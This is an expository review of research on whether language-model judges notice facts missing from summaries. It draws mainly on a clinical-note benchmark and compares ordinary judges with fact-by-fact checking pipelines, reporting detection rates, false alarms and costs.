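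This fits the explanation, but it would fit others too. A marker also shows where the gaps are, so the model only has to find the neighbouring lines in the original and copy what lies between them. People would find that easier too. Attention can also encode some absences. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* describes an internal feature that the word "twitter" suppresses, so the feature's activity implicitly signals that "twitter" has not appeared. But a feature tied to one word is far from a general ability to notice any deleted line. Real summaries also have no markers where the writer left something out.

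Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, helped a little, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9 to 69.6. Reasoning models often wrote text several times as long as the document, and Fu and colleagues suspect they were reconstructing the document to find what was missing.

### Scores of newer models

The leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, covers only the original 14 models, but later papers have tested others. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making evaluations easier to reproduce, reports a rerun with Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences, but only 23 to 45 on code, depending on the prompt. It found at least 93% of the deleted lines of code but scored low because of false alarms, listing 13 to 26 lines per document when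 fewer than four were missing on average.

The first full runs gave combined scores of 59 and 71 for the two prompts. The researchers then split the job into smaller chunks, added checks on the output and reran some chunks, which brought the scores to 92 and 96. Someone who pasted in the documents without these steps might get much worse results.

Tong and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and found that detecting added lines in code was nearly solved, but detecting deleted lines was still far from solved. On contracts, reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 but not Gemini. Putting a few stray spaces inside the code's long names improved the detection of deleted lines, so part of the difficulty with code may come from how models break up dense text. The gap between detecting deletions and additions has narrowed on poems and number sequences, with less sign of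 progress on code. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

AbsenceBench is easier than judging summaries in one important respect, because a deleted line is simply missing from the edited document, while a summary rewords its source and rightly leaves most of it out. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could solve their benchmark and still handle other kinds of omission badly. But the models they tested had to reproduce every missing line exactly, while a judge of summaries only has to say what important content is missing.

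### Judging one item and listing them all

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studies a related weakness in models that write answer keys and software tests. It compares judging, where the model decides whether one candidate belongs to a set, with listing, where the model has to produce the whole set. Checking a summary for false statements resembles judging, because the summary supplies each statement. Finding omissions also requires something like listing, because the judge needs to know what the summary should have contained.

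Their cleanest experiment uses lists of 15 English words and simple rules, such as "contains a double letter". The model either judges one word at a time against the rule or lists all the words that fit it. The table gives F1 scores for both tasks on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Judging | Listing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
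| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Some of the gap comes from the format. For example, the smallest model often listed words that weren't among the 15. The three smaller Qwen models did better when they had to mark every word yes or no in a single answer, but they still scored 0.23 to 0.30 lower than when they judged words one at a time. They did understand the rules, because the short programs they wrote for each rule picked out the right words almost perfectly.

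Reasoning nearly closed the gap because it let a model apply the rule to each word in turn. It helped less with writing software tests, where the model has to work out from a description what correct code should do. Reasoning cut the gap on that task from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8 but did not reduce it for GPT-5.1. Deciding what matters in a report is probably more like writing tests, since no simple rule determines the answer.

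### Why a reviewer can't certify that nothing is missing

Chen and colleagues also make a formal argument, which they call Observation 2, about a reviewer checking a list of acceptable answers. The reviewer can ask a perfectly reliable source whether a candidate is acceptable, but only for candidates they can name, and they have too few questions to cover every candidate that is not on the list. They also have no outside evidence of completeness, such as the true number of acceptable answers. Under these conditions, the reviewer can expose any wrong answer on the list with a single question but can't certify that the list is complete.

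Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are on the list, and the reviewer can check whether 89 of the 100 belong there. They check 89 of the 90 unlisted candidates and learn that none of them belongs. The list is still incomplete if the last unlisted candidate belongs, and the reviewer cannot tell from the 89 answers whether it does.

This applies to people as much as to models, and it limits only what a reviewer can certify. A reviewer may still think of the missing answer and ask about it. Chen and colleagues tested how often models do this, using 240 answer keys from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Each key listed words with a particular meaning. The reviewing model saw the key intact, with two wrong words added, or with two correct words removed, and had to propose corrections.

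| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Unneeded additions per intact key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught wrong words about six to seven times as often as they restored missing ones. For the largest model the ratio was 2.3, but it also proposed nearly five times as many unneeded additions. Some of those additions may have been correct, since WordNet lacks some real synonyms. All three models had to recall the missing words from memory, which a judge that has the source doesn't have to do.

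### Missing answers in a school assessment system

Chen and colleagues first noticed the pattern in an assessment system they ran for schools, with 43,227 scored items from ten models. Fill-in-the-blank questions needed a key listing every acceptable answer. Among 2,586 failures on these open questions, a commercial AI grader attributed 316 to answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in it. The system also reviewed its own keys, and each round left fewer wrong answers but more missing ones.

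The ratio of roughly ten to one is weak evidence. When the grader was rerun on the same open questions, it repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts, and Chen and colleagues report no independent check of how it classified the errors. The ratio also depends on both how often models make each kind of error and how often review removes it. If the grader tends to fail to detect missing answers, their true share could be even higher.

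### When the judge has the source

A judge of summaries is usually better placed to find missing content than the reviewer in Observation 2, because the source contains every fact the summary could have omitted. The judge can list the source's facts and check the summary for each one. Fox and colleagues found that missing content became easier to detect once a judge had such a list. The judge still can't be sure the list is complete. If it lists 40 facts and overlooks a 41st, checking the summary for those 40 won't reveal the gap.

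Even seeing every candidate does not ensure that a model will find what is missing. Chen and colleagues repeated their review test with GPT-5.1 and the 15-word lists, showing the model the rule and all 15 words. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the planted wrong words and restored 64% of the missing ones. It also removed words from 64% of the intact keys and added words to 54% of them. Elsewhere in the paper, they list showing every candidate as a condition they did not test, which conflicts with their description of this run.

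Chen and colleagues subtract those false-alarm rates, which leaves 30 points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones. The 9 points are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The subtraction seems too severe, because a success requires naming the particular missing word, while any unneeded addition counts as a false alarm. Even without the subtraction, GPT-5.1 failed to restore more than a third of the missing words, although it had only 15 words to scan and did not have to decide which were important.

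## What happens when a known fact is removed

Deleted lines and word lists are much simpler than real summaries. To measure how often a judge notices that a summary lacks an important fact, researchers need summaries in which they know what is missing. In 2026, Fox and colleagues built a large set of these from clinical notes, which summarize a doctor's conversation with a patient. Each flawed note has a complete version that differs by one fact, so the researchers can compare a judge's scores for the two.

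### Building an answer key

Public collections pair mock consultations with notes that doctors wrote. The simplest plan would have been to treat those notes as complete and delete a fact from each, but the audit described earlier had found material discrepancies, mostly missing facts, in all 98 notes. Some notes also turned a guess into a finding, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A judge that called such a note incomplete would often be right, yet the researchers would have counted a false alarm. (The auditor was a model with strict rules, and the doctors in one collection wrote terse notes by design, so the result doesn't show that they were careless.)

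The researchers therefore built the answer key from the transcripts. A model read each transcript without seeing any note and listed the facts a complete note should contain, each with a short supporting quotation. Three more model calls checked each list for unsupported facts, for trivia or important gaps, and for information that could not have come from the transcript. If serious problems remained after one revision, the researchers usually dropped the list.

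They tested this method on consultations they had written themselves and already had fact lists for. In the 27 consultations whose new lists passed the checks, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the original lists. It also listed more facts than the human authors had, an average of 42.4 per consultation compared with 24.1. A second pass kept only core facts, those whose absence a competent clinician would consider a deficiency. This reduced the average to between 24.8 and 32.6, depending on the group of consultations.

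A good note may leave out some of these facts. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, observes that deciding what a record can safely omit requires judgment. The benchmark measures only whether facts from the transcript appear in the note.

Models also graded how much each fact mattered. A fact was critical if getting it wrong could change what a clinician did or create a safety risk, supporting if the error would only weaken the record, and peripheral if it would have no plausible clinical consequence. Without written definitions, two models from the same family barely agreed on the grades (kappa 0.18). With a detailed rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66, but on a different set of items. When the models disagreed, the researchers used the lower grade.

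### Removing one fact

For the public consultations, a model corrected the doctor's note against the transcript and the fact list, with as few edits as possible. The corrected note served as the intact version. The researchers then made flawed versions of it, each with one fact deleted, added or altered.

Deleting a fact was difficult because clinical notes often state the same fact more than once. Of 1,791 facts the researchers located in the intact notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. They made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, and 55 failed verification, most often because some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. They discarded the failed attempts.

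They also deliberately left traces of the removed fact in some notes. Suppose a note records an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, under both "history" and "plan". Deleting both mentions removes the fact completely. Deleting only the one under "history" leaves a restatement. If the plan said only "a drug allergy", that deletion would leave a fragment.

The evaluation set covers 112 consultations, with one intact note for each. It also has 293 notes with an omission, of which 150 omit the fact completely, 86 keep a fragment of it and 57 keep a restatement of it. Another 202 notes contain false content, 95 with an added fact and 107 with an altered one.

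### Two ways to score a judge

Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the intact version, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. One judge scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave equal scores in 63%, so its result was 0.27 + 0.63 ÷ 2, or 0.585. In the remaining 10% of pairs, it scored the note that lacked the fact higher.

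In single-note detection, the judge sees one note without its paired version and either flags it or passes it. Fox and colleagues call detection usable if the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than chance would explain and the false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

### Results for eight judges

The researchers built eight judges from GPT-5.4 by combining three choices. Each judge checked either faithfulness alone or both faithfulness and completeness. It either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10. It was asked either once per note or eight times, in which case the researchers moved extreme answers closer to the rest and then averaged them all. Each judge saw the transcript and one note at a time, and went through the whole set three times.

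| Judge | Added or altered facts, paired | Omissions, paired | Omissions detected | False alarms | AUC for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.503 |
| Faithfulness, yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% | 0.512 |
| Both, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.542 |
| Both, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.562 |
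| Faithfulness, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.549 |
| Faithfulness, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.549 |
| Both, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% | 0.573 |
| Both, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.575 |

All eight judges were far better at telling intact notes from notes with added or altered facts than from notes with missing facts. Four of them were told to check only faithfulness, so there was little reason to expect them to notice omissions. The other four were also told to check completeness, which makes them a fairer test, but their paired results on omissions were still only 0.54 to 0.63.

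At a fixed cutoff, the judge that checked both qualities and gave one score flagged 58.7% of notes with an added or altered fact, 4.7% of notes with an omission and 5.7% of intact notes. It was therefore no more likely to flag a note with a missing fact than an intact one. A better cutoff would not have helped much, since none of the eight had an AUC above 0.575.

Some of the omissions the judges missed were serious. In all three runs, the best of the eight judges passed a note that left out the patient's clindamycin allergy. It also passed a note that left out a positive Murphy's sign, an examination finding that suggests an inflamed gallbladder.

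More elaborate prompts narrowed the gap but didn't close it. G-Eval scored 0.890 on added or altered facts and 0.568 on omissions. The researchers' strongest handwritten single prompt, which included eight worked examples about omissions, scored 0.754 on added or altered facts and 0.639 on omissions. At its own cutoff, it flagged 8.4% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of intact notes. That difference is larger than chance would explain, so the prompt technically meets the standard for usable detection, but it missed eleven of every twelve omissions. Only a judge that checked a list of facts one by one did better on omissions than on added or altered facts.

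Other research on this question is mixed. According to Fox and colleagues, Dahlberg and colleagues (2026) found that a clinical judge responded about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications in three languages. Hussain and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in chatbot responses about mental health, using a measure that depends on how common each kind of error is.

### Severity and surviving traces

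The table breaks down the omission results for the best judge, which checked both qualities and gave eight scores.

| Omission pairs | Number | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Fact removed completely | 150 | 0.690 |
| Fragment remains | 86 | 0.607 |
| Fact restated elsewhere | 57 | 0.526 |
| Critical fact | 151 | 0.683 |
| Supporting fact | 103 | 0.586 |
| Peripheral fact | 39 | 0.568 |

The judge did somewhat better when the missing fact was more important. Part of the difference between critical and supporting facts comes from how the researchers removed them, since 85 of the 151 critical facts disappeared completely, compared with 36 of the 103 supporting ones. If scores depended only on what traces of a fact remained, critical facts would have scored about 0.64 and supporting facts about 0.61, which accounts for roughly a third of the gap. Most peripheral facts also disappeared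 completely, yet they had the lowest score, so importance seems to have an effect of its own.

The table makes the effect of surviving traces look more certain than it is. For 45 facts, the benchmark contains two flawed notes that differ in how much of the fact remains. The strongest evidence from these pairs that judges flag complete removals more often was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

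It is also debatable whether a restated fact is missing. In 55 of the 61 restatement pairs in the full benchmark, the surviving mention is under a different heading from the deleted one. Someone who looked for an allergy only under "history" would miss it but could find it by reading the whole note, so a judge that passes such a note has arguably made no mistake. Leaving these pairs out would raise the best judge's overall result only from 0.634 to about 0.66, so they don't explain its poor performance.

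### Remedies that failed

Three common remedies improved the eight judges' paired discrimination on omissions, but none produced usable detection. Asking for completeness as well as faithfulness raised discrimination by an average of 0.052, using scores instead of verdicts raised it by 0.053, and asking eight times instead of once raised it by 0.036.

Wider instructions mostly made the judge flag more notes, whether or not they had an omission. When the yes/no judge had to check completeness too, its detection rate rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 8.9% to 31.8%. Among 100 notes with an omission and 100 intact ones, the judge given the wider instruction would catch about 31 more of the flawed notes and wrongly flag about 23 more of the intact ones.

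Even the remaining difference between this judge's detection rate and its false-alarm rate could be due to chance. The difference was only about 1.2 standard errors after the researchers combined the three runs into one majority verdict per note.

Asking the same judge for a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict moved its threshold for reporting an omission back up. Its detection rate fell from 40.3% to 4.7% and its false-alarm rate from 31.8% to 5.7%. Paired discrimination improved slightly, probably because an 11-point scale can record smaller differences than a yes-or-no answer can.

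Repeated votes helped little because the judges mostly made the same errors each time. Across the three runs, a judge gave the same note the same verdict 93.2% of the time.

### A small gain from rewording

Rewording the prompt helped in one case. The researchers' company, Composo, uses a faithfulness judge whose prompt states that omissions are not errors. They tested the judge with the original prompt, with that exclusion deleted, and with a new instruction to report clinically significant omissions.

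| Wording | Omissions, paired | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Exclusion deleted | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Instruction to report omissions | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Deleting the exclusion did not help. The explicit instruction nearly doubled detection compared with the version that had no exclusion, without raising the false-alarm rate, so it did more than lower the judge's threshold for flagging a note. The resulting judge flagged flawed notes about twice as often as intact ones and missed the usable standard only because its false-alarm rate was slightly above 10%. Some users might accept 12%, but the judge would still miss three in four omissions.

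### Automated prompt optimization

Fox and colleagues also used a program called GEPA to search for better prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on training examples and gives a second model a written account of the mistakes. The second model rewrites the prompt, and GEPA keeps the new version if it scores better.

The first search used 22 consultations and produced 21 candidate prompts, counting the three it started from. All 21 detected added or altered facts better than omissions, by 15 to 49 percentage points. The winning prompt's false-alarm rate rose from 9.1% on the notes used in the search to 21.9% on new notes, almost as high as its 23.0% detection rate on the new notes. A second search, aimed at the best of the eight judges, found no prompt better than the original.

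For the third search, the researchers divided the consultations into 45 for learning, 20 for choosing the winner and 47 for a final test. On the 20 consultations, the winning prompt for the best judge's design detected 12 of 48 omissions, while the original detected 1. Both wrongly flagged one of 20 intact notes. On the final 47 consultations, the winning prompt detected 11 of 131 omissions and the original detected 17, with the same false-alarm rate of 6.4%. Paired discrimination was almost identical, at 0.626 and 0.622. The judge assessed each note once during the search and eight times in the final test. Choosing a prompt from the 20 consultations alone would have brought no improvement over the original.

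In these searches, the judge could not reason before answering, even when a candidate prompt told it to work through the transcript's facts first. The winning prompt from the first search contained such an instruction, and it worked much better when the researchers later gave the judge a reasoning budget. The failed searches therefore show little about how well optimization could work with a judge that reasons.

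### How human reviewers compare

The closest human comparison comes from Biro and colleagues (2025), who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This gives little support to the idea that missing facts are harder for everyone to notice.

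This suggests that the large gap between detecting false content and detecting missing content may be specific to model judges. The evidence is indirect, because the physicians reviewed messages instead of notes and did not have the source document. With the source, people might show a gap too, since false statements are quicker to check than omissions.

Two other human results cited in the same paper show how much the task matters. In a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026), clinicians who did have the source found 50.4% of omissions. In a study by Shen and colleagues (2026), radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words in reports, but a missing word often leaves a sentence visibly wrong. Fox and colleagues did not test people on the notes from their own study, so there is no direct comparison with the eight judges.

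### Limits of the benchmark

The main results come from one model, GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off and answers limited to 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). The researchers chose these settings to match the cost and speed that companies usually accept. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.4. Allowing reasoning improved results with some prompts, but the gap between detecting false content and detecting missing content remained. A judge from the Gemini family showed a similar gap but caught more omissions on single notes.

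The two kinds of error are also not perfectly matched, because all 202 notes with added or altered facts came from an earlier round of construction, while 185 of the 293 omissions came from a newer one. Using only the newer omissions lowers the best judge's result from 0.634 to 0.610, which widens the gap. The same check was not possible for added and altered facts because there were no newer ones.

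The added or altered facts were also more often critical (at least 189 of 202) than the omissions (151 of 293). The headline comparison therefore somewhat exaggerates the judges' weakness on omissions, but the best judge still scored only 0.683 on critical omissions, compared with 0.939 on added and altered facts.

Some intact notes aren't fully complete. Of the 98 corrected doctors' notes, 17 still failed the strictest check, and one intact note never gives the patient's age, which the transcript states as 74. Some false alarms may therefore be correct objections. Paired discrimination is less affected because both notes in a pair share these gaps.

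The false-content results also have better outside support. On the physician-labeled medical texts described earlier, the best judge caught 51.3% of wrong statements at a 10% false-alarm rate. No comparable outside test exists for the omissions. The physician who checked samples of the benchmark is one of its authors, and no independent clinician has confirmed that doctors would consider leaving out the deleted facts a documentation failure.

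All the notes are in English and cover primary or outpatient care, with actors, simulated patients or invented conversations. Each flawed note has only one planted error, but real notes can have several. When the researchers tested the judges on notes from commercial products, detection and false-alarm rates both changed. Results could also differ for summaries of news, meetings or intelligence reports, because clinical notes have familiar headings and fairly settled expectations about what belongs under each.

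The researchers also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Fox, the lead author, and the others work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. The study tests Composo's own production judge, which did poorly on omissions, so the results don't favor the existing product. But the paper also recommends a method the researchers designed, which looks better when ordinary judges do badly. They have published the note pairs, prompts and benchmark judgments, so others can rerun the comparison with different models.

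## Checking a summary fact by fact

An ordinary completeness judge has to answer the open question of whether anything important is missing. In fact-by-fact checking, the judge instead answers many narrow questions, such as whether a clinical note records an allergy to clindamycin, and can answer each one by looking in the note. Fox and colleagues found that their eight ordinary judges barely noticed removed facts. Two methods based on fact-by-fact checking worked better, though both still missed most omissions.

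### How the method works

The invented intelligence reports illustrate the four steps. First, a model lists the key facts in the reports without seeing the summary, so that gaps in the summary can't shape the list. Second, a model grades how much each fact matters, marking the crossing as critical but not the fuel deliveries. Third, the judge looks for each fact in the summary. Fourth, a rule combines the results into a verdict on the whole summary, for example by flagging any that lacks a critical fact. Summary A fails under this rule even though it keeps eight of the ten facts, and the analyst can see from the flag which fact to look up.

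Fox and colleagues built a pipeline, a fixed series of model calls, that checks clinical notes this way. In one run, it extracted an average of 39.2 facts from each transcript. An audit step removed unsupported and duplicate facts, leaving an average of 37.6, and graded those as critical, supporting or peripheral. The judge then marked each fact as fully present, partly present or absent, and rechecked any it had marked absent. The pipeline flagged a note if a critical fact was absent.

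On the benchmark of notes with one planted error each, the pipeline detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission (72 of 293) and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones (3 of 112). The best of the eight ordinary judges detected 8.3% and wrongly flagged 6.5%. When the missing fact was critical, the pipeline detected 39.7% of the omissions. The researchers chose the flagging rule after seeing the pipeline's verdicts on 47 of the 112 consultations, which could have made the result look better than it should, but the detection rate was slightly higher (27.8%) on the other 65.

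### Why a rule beats an average

A more common approach is to average the verdicts into a completeness score. If a list has 38 facts, each one is worth 2.6 percentage points. An otherwise perfect note that omits the patient's allergy scores 97.4%. A note that includes the allergy but omits two trivial details scores 94.7%, so any pass mark high enough to reject the dangerous note also rejects the harmless one.

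Fox and colleagues compared a cutoff on the average score with a rule on critical facts, using the same verdicts on 131 notes with an omission and 47 intact notes. Intact notes averaged 95.3%, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. With the false-alarm rate at 2.1% for both methods, the cutoff detected 7.6% of omissions and the rule detected 20.6%.

The rule works only if the list separates critical facts from the rest. Also flagging notes that lacked a supporting fact raised detection to 59.0%, but it raised false alarms to 35.7% because good notes often omit such facts. A cruder method listed about 62 facts per consultation without grading them, and flagged any note that did not fully cover them all. It flagged 98.7% of intact notes.

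### The same procedure in one prompt

The second method uses the winning prompt from the first automated search with GEPA. The judge is asked to list the transcript's facts, check the note for each one and then give a score from 0 to 10. This prompt had worked badly without reasoning, so Fox and colleagues ran it again with high reasoning effort and a limit of 12,000 tokens. The judge now gave most intact notes a 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

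| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered facts | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact and its grade | A score below 10 |

(The pipeline's figures for paired discrimination use its average score, since the rule gives no score to compare.)

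The single prompt finds more omissions, but its flag only gives a clinician a reason to reread the note against the transcript. It also can't match the pipeline's low false-alarm rate without losing most of its advantage in detection. At the next stricter cutoff, it detected 14.3% of omissions with 0.9% false alarms. The price difference may be smaller than the table suggests, because $0.046 seems to be the cost of one run, while the detection rate comes from three runs. Single runs detected 38.6% to 41.0% of omissions, with false-alarm rates between 6.2% and 9.8%.

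The pipeline is poor at detecting false content, since adding an invented finding to a summary doesn't remove any of the listed facts. Anyone using it would need a separate faithfulness judge.

### How many flags would be correct

How often a flag is correct depends on how common omissions are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission. At the benchmark rates, the pipeline would flag about 25 of those and 24 of the 900 complete notes, so about 50% of its flags would be correct. The single prompt would flag 37 incomplete notes and 56 complete ones, so about 40% of its flags would be correct. Switching from the pipeline to the prompt would mean checking 44 more notes to find 12 more incomplete ones.

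Approval would still be weak evidence that a note was complete. About 7.9% of the notes passed by the pipeline and 7.0% of those passed by the prompt would be incomplete, compared with 10% of all notes.

These percentages are rough because the false-alarm rates come from only 112 intact notes. Within the 95% confidence intervals for those rates, the share of correct flags could range from 26% to 75% for the pipeline and from 25% to 57% for the prompt, so it is unclear which method's flags are more reliable.

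Both methods also raised many more false alarms on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran them on 261 notes from three commercial products. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of them. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes and 22.4% of the other 174, while the prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. If 10% of notes had omissions, about one flag in five would be correct for either method. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the panel didn't confirm, so the share of correct flags could be higher.

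With a new cutoff chosen on the real notes, the prompt detected 32.2% of omissions with 5.2% false alarms, close to its benchmark performance. A user would therefore need local notes known to be complete to set the cutoff. The researchers did not retune the pipeline. It flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them it identified the same missing fact as the panel, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

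### What produces the improvement

Fact-by-fact checking gives the judge a list of facts, makes it answer separately for each one, and often uses more computation. To separate these effects, Fox and colleagues tested several versions on the same 131 omission pairs. The last row shows a pipeline that uses less computation because it lists the facts and checks them without auditing or grading them first.

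| What the judge had | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.570 |
| One overall score, with the fact list in the prompt | 0.634 |
| One overall score, with reasoning | 0.670 |
| One overall score, with the fact list and reasoning | 0.699 |
| A separate verdict on each fact, without reasoning | 0.786 |

The list alone closed about 30% of the gap between the first row and the last, reasoning alone closed 46%, and the two together closed 60%. The rest of the improvement appeared only when the judge had to give a verdict on every fact. When it had the list but gave one overall score, it used only four different values across 198 notes, so a single missing fact often didn't change the score.

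Both rows with a fact list and one overall score come from single runs, and three runs of the plain judge ranged from 0.508 to 0.603, so the exact shares are uncertain. The cheaper pipeline's three runs ranged from 0.771 to 0.801, so its advantage is larger than this variation.

The evidence that GEPA's prompt works because it tells the judge to list facts is weaker. With the same reasoning budget, it scored 0.669, while a plain prompt that only asked about faithfulness and completeness scored 0.670. Reasoning may have led the judge to work through the facts under either prompt. GEPA's prompt had a usable cutoff because it gave intact notes a perfect 10, but the researchers did not test whether the plain prompt would do the same.

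A longer list of facts helps up to a point. On the full benchmark, a judge with a checklist of about 25 items per consultation reached 0.647, while the average score from the 62-fact method reached 0.817. On the smaller set of pairs, the 62-fact method reached 0.801, about as well as the cheaper pipeline did with 39 facts.

The benchmark may favor the pipeline, because the researchers made the answer key by extracting facts from transcripts, and the pipeline extracts facts in a similar way with the same model. But the 62-fact method used different prompts and a different extraction model, and it did about as well. The study's physician author also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. A review of ten notes by someone who helped design the study isn't conclusive,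 but both checks suggest that the pipeline's advantage doesn't come only from how the researchers built the test.

### Deciding which facts matter

The procedure's weak point is the importance grade. The two frontier models that barely agreed without written definitions (kappa 0.177) gave the same grade 66% of the time, but one graded as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other graded as supporting. If only critical facts trigger a flag, that disagreement changes which notes a clinician sees.

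Two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 with the written rubric that Fox and colleagues used for the benchmark. The models and the details had also changed, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the rubric. When the researchers repeated the original type of comparison with the rubric, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, which suggests that the rubric accounts for most of the improvement.

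Agreement between models doesn't make the grades right. One model called 51% of details critical without the rubric and 64% with it. The physician author regraded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's flags and called only one critical at first, then six after a second look that was no longer blind, though all ten seemed clinically significant. An independent clinician later applied the rubric to 12 findings from commercial notes, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on three. The rubric therefore seems consistent to within about one grade, but the pipeline's decision depends on a one-grade difference. Someone checking intelligence reports or meeting summaries would have to write and test a different rubric.

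### Learning importance from past summaries

Another way to decide what matters is to look at what people have included before, as *OmitEHR* does for summaries of hospital stays. GPT-5 mini labeled 2.9 million sentences from the records of 5,000 admissions by whether their content appeared in the doctors' summaries. A smaller model learned to predict those labels. For a new admission, it picks the 100 sentences that a doctor would most likely have covered. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers their content, and the system reports any omissions.

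Two clinicians reviewed the system's ten highest-ranked findings for each of 25 admissions, along with ten from a pipeline in which GPT-5 mini judged importance directly. They did not know which system had produced each finding.

| | Learned importance | GPT-5 mini's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) |
| Confirmed by both | 71 of 250 (28.4%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |
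| Admissions with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The learned version was also 5.6 to 6.7 times cheaper, because the language model checked only 100 sentences however long the record was.

These are good results for a tool that suggests omissions to a reviewer, but they measure only how many of its suggestions were right. Nobody read the full records to count the omissions it missed. In a separate test, the top 100 sentences contained on average only 52% of those labeled as belonging in the summary, partly because many records have more than 100 such sentences. The review also included no decoys, so it can't show how readily the clinicians would have confirmed something unimportant. The clinicians often disagreed, and about half of the findings that one confirmed were not confirmed by the other.

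Past summaries are also an imperfect guide to what matters. If doctors regularly omit something they should record, a model trained on their summaries will learn to treat it as unimportant. This is a practical concern, because the audit of clinician-written notes described earlier found that missing facts were the most common kind of discrepancy in one collection.

### Checklists written by experts

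People can also decide in advance what every summary of a certain kind should contain. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) uses a 26-item checklist that experts designed for summaries of civil rights lawsuits. The items include the filing date, the parties, the remedies sought and the terms of any settlement. A model extracts the value of each item from an expert's summary and from the summary being tested, and the score measures how well the two sets match.

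A fixed checklist removes much of the disagreement about importance, but it can't cover everything. In 78% of the expert summaries, Dou and colleagues found facts that fitted none of the 26 items, an average of 6.8 per summary. They added a separate score for these facts.

The method also needs an expert's summary for comparison, which takes one to four hours to write. So the researchers tried filling in the checklist from the court documents, which can run to hundreds of thousands of words. The best score was 46.9 out of 100, which GPT-4.1 achieved by reading all the documents and answering one item at a time. GPT-5 scored 72.2 when it filled in the checklist from an expert's summary instead.

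The gap probably overstates how often the models failed to find information. The standard appears to be the expert's summary, so a correct detail that the expert chose to leave out counts as an error. Deciding what belongs in a summary is again part of the difficulty.

Another method gave a model tools for searching the documents and reading selected passages. A small open model, run separately for each checklist item, scored 43.5 and used 36% fewer tokens than GPT-4.1. A single run for all 26 items did worse, which is further evidence for asking about one thing at a time. Reading every document in pieces recovered more facts but also collected many wrong or unneeded ones, and its best score was 38.8.

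### Facts that survive elsewhere in the summary

Even with a good list, the checking step can miss a deletion when the note still restates the fact. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes in which Fox and colleagues had left a restatement of the removed fact. The single prompt flagged four, or 7.0%, about the same as its false-alarm rate on intact notes. It flagged 53.3% of notes from which the fact had disappeared completely and 27.9% of those in which only a fragment survived.

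Under the cheaper pipeline's checking prompt, a fact counts as present even if it appears in an unexpected section, so a judge that passes these notes is following its instructions. In 37 of the 61 such pairs in the full benchmark, the fact was still in the assessment and plan.

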